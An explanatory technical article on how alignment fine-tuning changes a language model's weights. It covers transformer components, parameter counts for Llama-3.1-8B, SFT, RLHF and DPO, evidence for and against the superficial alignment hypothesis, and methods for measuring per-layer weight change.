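# Which layers and components change during alignment fine-tuning

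## The parts of a language model and the stages of its training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece across an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Alignment fine-tuning then trains the same network on far less data to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. This produces a tuned model, which companies often label "instruct" or "chat". Both phases adjust the network's weights, which are the numbers it uses to multiply the values passing through it.

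Alignment fine-tuning slightly changes a language model's weights, and even a small modern model has several billion of them. Researchers who try to find which changes turn the model into an assistant usually point to layers at a certain depth, such as the last few, or to a type of component. Their answers help show how much of a network one has to train to align it. They also provide evidence for or against the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining and that alignment teaches only which format and style to use.

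### One token's path through the network

The standard design for a language model is the decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all use, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public and researchers have often studied its internals.

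A prompt might ask the model to explain the moon landing to a small child. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding is a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The row for the token "landing" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector that every later component takes as input and adds to.

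The vector then goes through 32 layers of identical build. Each layer holds an attention module followed by an MLP, or feed-forward network. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer turns the incoming vector $x$ into $x''$ like this:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

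Norm, short for normalization, rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each of its 4,096 entries by a learned weight. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and skips the older step of subtracting their mean.

Attention moves information between positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads per layer, all working in parallel. At "landing", a head multiplies the vector by its query matrix to get a query $q_i$; at the same position and at each earlier one, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The match between query and key sets how much each position contributes:

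$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of a head, and the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix maps the average to a vector that is added to the residual stream. A head that gives "moon" a large weight when processing "landing" carries information from "moon" to "landing". Information cannot move from "landing" to "moon", because each position can use only itself and earlier positions.

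The MLP works on each position separately. Two matrices (gate and up) expand the vector into 14,336 neuron activations, and a third (down) turns those back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known interpretation of the MLP as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output weights add associated content whenever the pattern occurs. This is one reason people look for factual knowledge in the MLPs.

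The last layer's output goes through one more normalization and then the output head, a matrix that produces a score for every vocabulary entry. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To write a reply, the software picks a token using the probabilities at the final position, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Because every module adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of 32 attention modules and 32 MLPs. If the scaling in the last normalization is treated as fixed, the score of any candidate token splits exactly into one contribution per module, so it makes sense to credit part of a prediction to a particular module. But the residual stream is also the only channel between components in different layers and positions (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the formal version), so changing a weight in layer 3 changes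 the input to all the layers above it. A module in layer 25 can therefore behave quite differently in the tuned model even if its own weights have barely changed.

### How many weights each part holds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) gives enough dimensions to count nearly all of the model's parameters. The 8B model has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 wide and an MLP 14,336 wide. Its 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are each a quarter the size of the query matrix. The Llama Team rounds the vocabulary to 128,000. The configuration file with a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face gives the exact figure, 128,256, and shows that the embedding and the output head are separate matrices, whereas some other models use one matrix for both.

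| Part of Llama-3.1-8B | How the count arises | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 | 6.5% |
| Attention modules | 32 layers × 41,943,040 | 1,342,177,280 | 16.7% |
| MLPs | 32 layers × 176,160,768 | 5,637,144,576 | 70.2% |
| Normalization | 65 vectors × 4,096 | 266,240 | 0.003% |
| Output head | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525,336,576 | 6.5% |
| Whole model | | 8,030,261,248 | |

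The attention figure covers two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 (query and output) and two of 4,096 × 1,024 (key and value). The MLP figure covers three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336. The code in *Implementing Llama Model Architecture* shows two normalization vectors in each layer, and Hasgeek's *Decoding Llama3* describes one more outside the layers, which makes 65 vectors. The total parameter count matches the 8.03 billion that NVIDIA lists for the instruct version.

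A finding that "most of the change" is in the MLPs may only reflect their size. An MLP has 4.2 times as many weights as the attention module in the same layer. If fine-tuning changed every weight in a layer by the same amount, about 81 percent of the summed squared change would be in the MLP.

### What each training stage does

Pretraining adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens and weights $\theta$, the quantity to maximize is

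$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the model card *Llama 3.1 8B*. A pretrained network continues documents, so if the text so far looks like a line from a list of exercises, a good continuation is another exercise.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the arithmetic and changes the data. The examples are now prompts $x$ with desired responses $y$, and only the response counts, as the two formulas in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) make plain when set side by side:

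$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The examples usually follow a template in which special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. SFT can use a large amount of data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports SFT on roughly 159 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model in an open Swiss family, after about 19 trillion tokens of pretraining.

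Preference tuning uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. A penalty on divergence from a frozen reference copy keeps it from drifting too far. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the size of this stage at 100 million to 10 billion tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimizes

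$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the reference holds. In words: make the preferred response more likely relative to the reference, and the rejected one less so. Both methods restrain the model's output probabilities. Neither contains any instruction about which weights should move.

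A newer stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in this stage of Mellum 2's training had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose errors might have dominated the training signal.

Developers combine the stages differently, and "tuned model" can refer to a model trained with any combination. The Llama Team ran several rounds of SFT and DPO, together with rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best), and avoided more complex reinforcement learning because they considered it less stable. Meta's model card describes the same models as trained with RLHF, so the label doesn't reliably identify the method. Xu and colleagues ran SFT, more SFT on long documents, reinforcement learning on checkable answers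 and then DPO, and gave their smaller model a final stage based on a published charter of principles. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a variant of its open model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Alignment fine-tuning starts from the base weights and normally keeps the same architecture. Every matrix in the tuned model therefore has a counterpart of the same shape in the base model, so one can subtract them entry by entry to get $\Delta\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$, or move a matrix from either model into the other. Neither works for two networks pretrained separately, even if they have the same shape. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP, with their input and output weights, leaves its behavior unchanged, so neuron 500 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another. A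 fine-tuned model inherits its neuron order from the base model.

The subtraction combines all the changes made between the two snapshots. The difference between Meta's base and instruct versions, for example, includes every round of SFT and DPO. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a third model to the comparison, the Tulu 3 SFT model, which starts from the same Llama-3.1-8B base. This isolates the changes from Tulu 3's SFT stage, but not Meta's. Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are better for separating the stages because their developers released checkpoints from successive stages.

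A "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data. Xu and colleagues found that a small share of instruction-formatted data late in pretraining improved instruction-following scores. The developers also mixed in SFT examples during the phases that extended the context window. These examples made up 22 to 25 percent of the tokens, excluding a subsample of data from the cooldown (the stretch of pretraining in which the learning rate falls), but well under 1 percent of the SFT tokens counted toward the loss. When a base model has already been trained on data in the format used for its later tuning, the difference between base and tuned weights understates how much instruction data changed the network.

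Some fine-tuning methods leave the original matrices unchanged. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it, and the model computes with $W + BA$. For the query matrix in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The change $BA$ then has a rank of at most 16 by construction, and it is zero wherever the experimenter attached no LoRA matrices. If a LoRA-tuned model changed only in its attention modules, the reason may simply be that the experimenter attached LoRA matrices only there.

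### Most changed, sufficient, necessary

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example of what this training achieves. The prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, produces a list of similar requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the big bang. InstructGPT, the tuned model, begins an answer about people going to the moon. Fortune (2022) used the same prompt to show how hard it was to get GPT-3 to write what a user wanted.

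Suppose a researcher has the weights of both models in such a pair and wants to locate the change from continuing a question to answering it. Locating the change could mean any of three things.

- **Most changed:** which parts differ most between the two models? Subtract the weights and rank the differences.
- **Sufficient:** which parts are enough to produce the behavior? Put the tuned version of those parts into the base model and see whether it now explains the moon landing.
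- **Necessary:** which parts can the behavior not do without? Put the base version of those parts into the tuned model and see whether it goes back to listing requests.

Different ways of identifying which layers matter may give different answers. If fine-tuning trains layers 10 and 20 each to write a signal for "answer this" into the residual stream, and either signal is enough, then each layer is sufficient but neither is necessary, because reverting one leaves the other's signal in place. If instead layer 10 writes the signal and only a retrained layer 20 can use it, both layers are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. In both cases, the largest weight change might be in layer 30, where the model learned to format code. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones involves no prompt, so it cannot separate changes that matter for answering questions from changes that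 matter for something else.

Many experiments test whether a component is necessary by disabling it instead of restoring its base weights. If an attention head carries the words of the question forward, disabling it will ruin the answer even if alignment fine-tuning never altered that head. This method identifies components the behavior depends on, including ones that alignment fine-tuning did not change.

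Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found this kind of divergence in real models, mainly in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of Llama-3.1-8B. Their main example was an instruction to reply entirely in capital letters. Disabling a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, sharply reduced compliance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Disabling a set of MLP neurons in the early layers reduced compliance more, and restoring them recovered substantially more of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons create the signal and the heads collect and route it. No single neuron accounted for the behavior, though disabling a fairly small group could make it collapse, so a search that tests components one at a time could easily miss them. The raw weight changes were also larger on average in the MLPs than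 in attention, which fits their account, but they state that this is not a causal test of location.

The researchers' evidence covers six formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or adding a title, which they selected because the internal signal was strong enough to measure. Answering a question instead of continuing it is a broader behavior and may well be spread differently through the network.

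## The claim that alignment changes style and leaves knowledge alone

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model gains its knowledge "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That subdistribution is the helpful reply, one of the many kinds of text in the pretraining data. A testable corollary is that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

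### A thousand examples

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes SFT of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference tuning. The researchers took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They made the prompts as varied as they could and kept the responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

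Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged its answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. These were the models of April 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The comparison with the fifth model is more informative, because that model started from the same LLaMA base and was trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA.

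Two smaller experiments also supported this claim. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a 16-fold increase in training data from Stack Exchange did not raise the average grade ChatGPT gave its responses. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training set, the share of excellent replies in live dialogue rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, though 30 examples seem far too few to teach conversation from scratch.

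All of these results rest on judgments of the model's replies. Zhou and colleagues did not measure what the model knew before and after training, so the evidence that alignment leaves knowledge alone is indirect. A small dataset also does not guarantee a small change to the weights, since training can pass over the same examples many times. The team kept LIMA checkpoints from between the fifth and tenth passes.

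### Counting the tokens that change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. The tuned model first answers a question $q$, always choosing its most probable token, which gives an answer $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ At each position $t$, the base model then receives the question plus the tuned model's answer so far, $o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}$. The researchers sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and look up the rank $\eta$ of the token the tuned model actually chose:

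- unshifted, if $\eta = 1$ (both models have the same first choice)
- marginal, if $\eta$ is 2 or 3
- shifted, if $\eta > 3$

Over 1,000 questions, 77.7 percent of token positions were unshifted, and 92.2 percent were unshifted or marginal. In each of three pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, only 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted. One of the tuned models was tuned with RLHF and the other two with SFT alone. In an example about dog breeds, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", along with apologies, list openings and closing reminders. Shifts were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on.

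The method helps the base model a lot by supplying the start of the answer. Given only the moon-landing prompt, GPT-3 produced more requests. Continuing a reply that already begins "Thank you for asking! The" is the kind of prediction a model learns in pretraining. This is part of Lin and colleagues' point, since it shows that the base model can supply the facts when the opening is right. But it also means that changing a single token near the start can produce an entirely different reply, even though that token counts as only one position among hundreds in the percentages.

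In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a chess analogy to raise a further problem. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but working out which of the other 5 percent to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Later measurements on reasoning models support the earlier findings. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base and trained models gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83 percent of token positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other. Even so, inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions progressively recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into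 the trained model's solutions removed it. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions.

It is also hard to tell from a word alone whether it is only stylistic. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted words such as "But" and "So". Lin and colleagues would class these as discourse markers, and therefore as stylistic, though "But" in the middle of a proof may introduce the correction of a mistake. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' ranking and reports that reinforcement learning shifted a very small set of tokens, concentrated on computation and reasoning, while SFT shifted many formatting and descriptive tokens. So the finding that alignment mainly shifts stylistic tokens may depend on the kind of training.

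### Getting the behavior with a prompt

If the base model already has the knowledge it needs, a good prompt might replace alignment tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which puts a system prompt and three worked examples, totaling 1,011 tokens, before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, against 4.47 for its tuned version and 2.90 for the base model with only a plain template. Lin and colleagues add that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

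The result was weaker on MT-Bench, a more standard test that scores two-turn conversations out of ten. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 in its tuned version. GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL and 8.99 in its tuned version. Most of the difference for GPT-4 was on the second turn, which the single-turn examples in the prompt do not demonstrate.

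Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, which always take the top token and penalize repetition. With these settings, the Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with them. Random sampling had masked some of the base model's ability to follow instructions. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting, so fine-tuning makes good replies less dependent on how tokens are chosen.

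URIAL changes no weights, so whatever it elicits was available in the base model. It is weaker evidence on whether tuning leaves knowledge alone. Lin and colleagues report a case where it seems not to. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL answered correctly, while the tuned Mistral said no. They also cite earlier measurements in which tuning on one instruction dataset cut Llama-13B's score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. Output scores cannot show whether a wrong answer means that the fact is gone or only that the model no longer produces it.

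### Following instructions after training on something else

To test how little training would suffice, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the responses from the LIMA dataset with the instructions removed, so the model never saw which request each response answered. An automated judge preferred its replies to those of a model tuned on the full pairs 43.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The base model, without any fine-tuning, won 2.4 percent of the time against the same fully tuned model.

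Their explanation is that the base model already matches requests to responses. In 80.4 percent of cases, base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the correct response to an instruction than to a response written for a different instruction. The tuned model did so in 77.4 percent. Both responses may still be much less probable than a continuation that adds more requests. Training on responses raises the probability of responses in general, and the model's existing ranking then favors the one that fits the instruction.

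Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of response could also make a model follow other kinds of instructions. A Llama-2-7B fine-tuned only on grade-school math problems won 23.7 percent of comparisons against the properly tuned model, and one fine-tuned only on poems won 22.9 percent. The poetry model usually answered normally when asked for something unlike a poem. The exception was a model fine-tuned on chess games, which replied to nearly everything with more chess and won 2.1 percent.

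Hewitt and colleagues then dropped training altogether and wrote three rules by hand. The rules define a probability distribution $p_{\text{rules}}$, which they multiply with that of the base model:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$w$ is a candidate token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. One rule makes the end-of-text token more likely as the reply gets longer. Another penalizes any token the reply has already used. The last adjusts 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every position. For instance, it makes "I" and "should" less likely because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with them.

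Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons with all three rules, 10.4 percent without the end-of-text rule, 14.3 percent without the repetition rule, and 16.3 percent without the 15 adjustments.

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding numbers to the output scores before the softmax, so this adapter acts entirely after the last layer. Its results show that a substantial part of the change from base model to assistant can happen there. But they fall far short of the whole change, since 24.4 percent is about half of the 50 percent that would mean parity, and some of the replies Hewitt and colleagues print are coherent but don't really answer the question.

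Llama 2's pretraining may already have included instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the training experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any. They reached similar conclusions, but they tried the rules only on Llama-2-7B.

### The case that post-training teaches more than style

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that this evidence came from chat, where a change of style is most of what a judge sees. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for particular tasks and scored them on benchmarks. Performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

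$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the fit gave $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$, so ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. For the same model on coding, $b = 23.43$, and a tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by only about 1.1. Performance therefore keeps rising with more data, but on some tasks the curve is close to the plateau we would expect under the hypothesis.

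Their most damaging result is that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, usually preferred the less accurate of two models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5 percent. Shown both sets of answers with the prompt from the LIMA study, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24 percent. The judge did favor the more accurate model on questions that need two facts in sequence, but its errors on mathematics make its preferences weak evidence about capabilities.

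Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped decreasing after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept decreasing as more examples were added, up to the full dataset.

To test knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its training cutoff. Accuracy on direct questions about the events rose from 8 to 65 percent, but this is mostly memorization because those questions were also the training prompts. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, accuracy rose from 12 to 37 percent, and it reached 55 percent when the model had first had SFT on multi-step questions. Fine-tuning can evidently put new facts into the weights. This refutes the version of the hypothesis they set out to test, in which knowledge comes "entirely" from pretraining, though Zhou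 and colleagues had written "almost entirely".

The reasoning results are harder to interpret. A model that improves on GSM8K after 7,500 examples may have learned to reason better, or may have learned to use reasoning it could already do in some contexts. Lambert (2025) also disputes the hypothesis in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but he leans toward the second reading in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors already latent in the base model. He accepts that it can also teach new skills, but considers eliciting existing ones far more efficient. His evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics prompts can far surpass SFT on millions of examples.

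Lambert objects mainly to the word "superficial". He argues that a base model that learns to write out long chains of reasoning, and then scores higher on a wide range of tests, has changed in a way that matters, regardless of where the underlying abilities came from. He largely agrees with Zhou and colleagues about the source of the capabilities, but disagrees about how much data it takes to bring them out and whether the result is only a change in format.

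### Redefining the claim as a program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They take a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, and ask for the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use a model with weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

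The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program with access to a pretrained model.

This puts earlier arguments on one scale, because each method can be written as a program. For a prompt like URIAL's, the program contains the prompt. For a small fine-tuning set like LIMA's, it contains the data, trains the model on it and then answers. For a LoRA adapter, it contains the adapter's weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built all three kinds of program for Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, another open model family. They used the model itself to compress prompts and data, and they counted the Python script but not standard software libraries.

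| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits (151 KB) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) | 58.4%, its plateau |

Without any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.63 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Most of the 4,358 bits that lift a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2 percent must be the Python script, since the scripts for prompting and for training on data take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits. That leaves at most 1,526 bits, or about 191 bytes, for the prompt or data.

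The next 6.2 percentage points required a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs did not score much higher. This largely reconciles the two sides on how much information is needed. Zhou and colleagues were right that a tiny amount can produce most of the performance, and Raghavendra and colleagues were right that the remainder takes far more. The disagreement came from leaving $\delta$ unstated. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say which program length would count as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff.

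The SmolLM3 figure is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis because fifty billion bits is a long program, roughly enough to store every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each. But all of these lengths are upper bounds. Finding the true minimum is impossible in general, and a much shorter program may exist.

They also measured how post-training changes the lengths. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained version anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Strong performance therefore takes far fewer bits after post-training. Both models' post-training had included the GSM8K training data, which could explain part of the effect.

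A short program shows that the pretrained model supplied most of what the task needs, but not that the rest was style. Program length measures only the number of bits, whether they fix a format or a reasoning step.

### What the hypothesis implies about location

The hypothesis does not specify which layers change. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant for safety training that attributes safety gains to small reorientations of decision directions. This variant is closer to a claim about the network's internals, but it does not specify at what depth the changes occur.

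Under this hypothesis, the base model lacks only a format, so a modest intervention such as a prompt, a few trained parameters or a small transplanted part should be enough to turn it into a passable assistant. The tuned model should also retain the base model's facts.

Alignment could change style, leave knowledge alone and still move every weight in the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that their largest dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, while their smallest model has 3 billion parameters. Anyone with the base weights, the data and the training code could rerun the fine-tuning and get the same weight change. The change therefore contains little more information than the data and the code, about one bit for every hundred weights, even if it is spread over every layer.

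Even if alignment changed only style, it could still change early layers. The model chooses words at the end, but to open with "Sure, here is a recipe", it first has to detect that the text is a request addressed to an assistant, and that can happen at any depth. Sun and colleagues traced much of one almost purely stylistic behavior, replying in capital letters, to MLP neurons in the early layers. Hewitt and colleagues' rules show that an adjustment after the last layer can produce some of the effects of alignment fine-tuning, but not that gradient descent produces them there.

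Large changes near the output are also compatible with altered knowledge. A retrained late layer could block a fact that earlier layers retrieve correctly, and the model would then give a wrong answer even though only its last layers had changed. Large changes near the input, in turn, could reflect only a change of style.

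## Measuring how far the weights moved in each layer

The most direct way to see where alignment fine-tuning changed a network is to subtract the base weights from the tuned weights and rank the layers by the size of the difference. This usually takes the least compute of any method, because neither model has to run.

### Turning a subtraction into one number per layer

The researcher loads both checkpoints, pairs the matrices by name and computes $\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{tuned}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$ for each pair. Cosine similarity offers a quick first check that the tuned model descends from that base checkpoint. It treats each matrix as one long vector and is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a similarity of 0.00 between the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B and the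 main release of its base model. The real ancestor appears to be a checkpoint on a separate branch, with a similarity of 0.995. A study that measures only the shape of an update could miss such a mismatch. Stable rank, which measures how concentrated a change is in its strongest direction and ignores its overall size, was almost the same for the difference between the two unrelated networks as for the real SFT update.

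Each $\Delta W$ holds millions of numbers. Three summaries are common, where $n$ is the number of weights in the matrix:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_{\mathrm{base}}\|_F}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The Frobenius norm of the change in a weight matrix measures its total size. Dividing this by the Frobenius norm of the original matrix gives the change relative to the original weights. The root-mean-square change measures how far a typical weight moved.

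The Frobenius norm grows with the number of weights, which makes it a poor way to compare parts of different sizes. Suppose fine-tuning moved every weight in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B by exactly 0.0001:

| Part of the layer | Weights | Frobenius norm of the change | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key matrix | 4,194,304 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Query matrix | 16,777,216 | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| Whole attention module | 41,943,040 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
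| MLP | 176,160,768 | 1.33 | 0.0001 |

The norm of the weight change is about twice as large for the MLP as for the attention module, even though individual weights moved equally far in both. The MLP has 4.2 times as many weights, and when every weight moves the same distance, the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights. The square root of 4.2 is 2.05.

The relative norm has a different weakness. It can rank a layer high simply because the layer's original weights were small. If the weights in one matrix are typically around 0.02 and those in another around 0.01, the same movement of 0.0001 is a 0.5 percent change in the first and a 1 percent change in the second.

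Some studies instead report the cosine similarity between $W_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{tuned}}$. When the change is at right angles to the original matrix, a relative change of $\epsilon$ gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$, so even a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a relative change of about 14 percent.

### Every layer moves, usually by a few percent or less

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruct versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 291 tensors (the named arrays that hold the weights) differed between the two versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, all but 2 of the 339 tensors differed, and those 2 were small bias vectors. The changes were mostly small, and every layer had a cosine similarity of 0.99 or higher with its base counterpart.

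| Model | Layers | Mean relative change | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

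The relative change in weights varies far more between models than between layers of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B it is between 4 and 5 percent in every layer, so ranking the layers would rely on very small differences. The training recipe seems to matter a great deal, since the mean relative change was 14.0 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and 0.6 percent for v0.3, which was released eight months later.

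Wang's score for a layer is a plain average over its tensors. Two of the nine tensors in a Llama layer are normalization vectors, which count for 22 percent of the average but hold only 8,192 of the layer's 218 million weights.

Wang describes the depth profile in detail only for Gemma-2-2B, where the two measures rank the layers differently. The middle layers moved most and the late layers least by relative change, but divergence measured by cosine similarity rises almost steadily with depth. Rescaling is one way the two measures can differ, since multiplying a matrix by 1.05 changes every weight by 5 percent but leaves its cosine similarity to the original at exactly 1.

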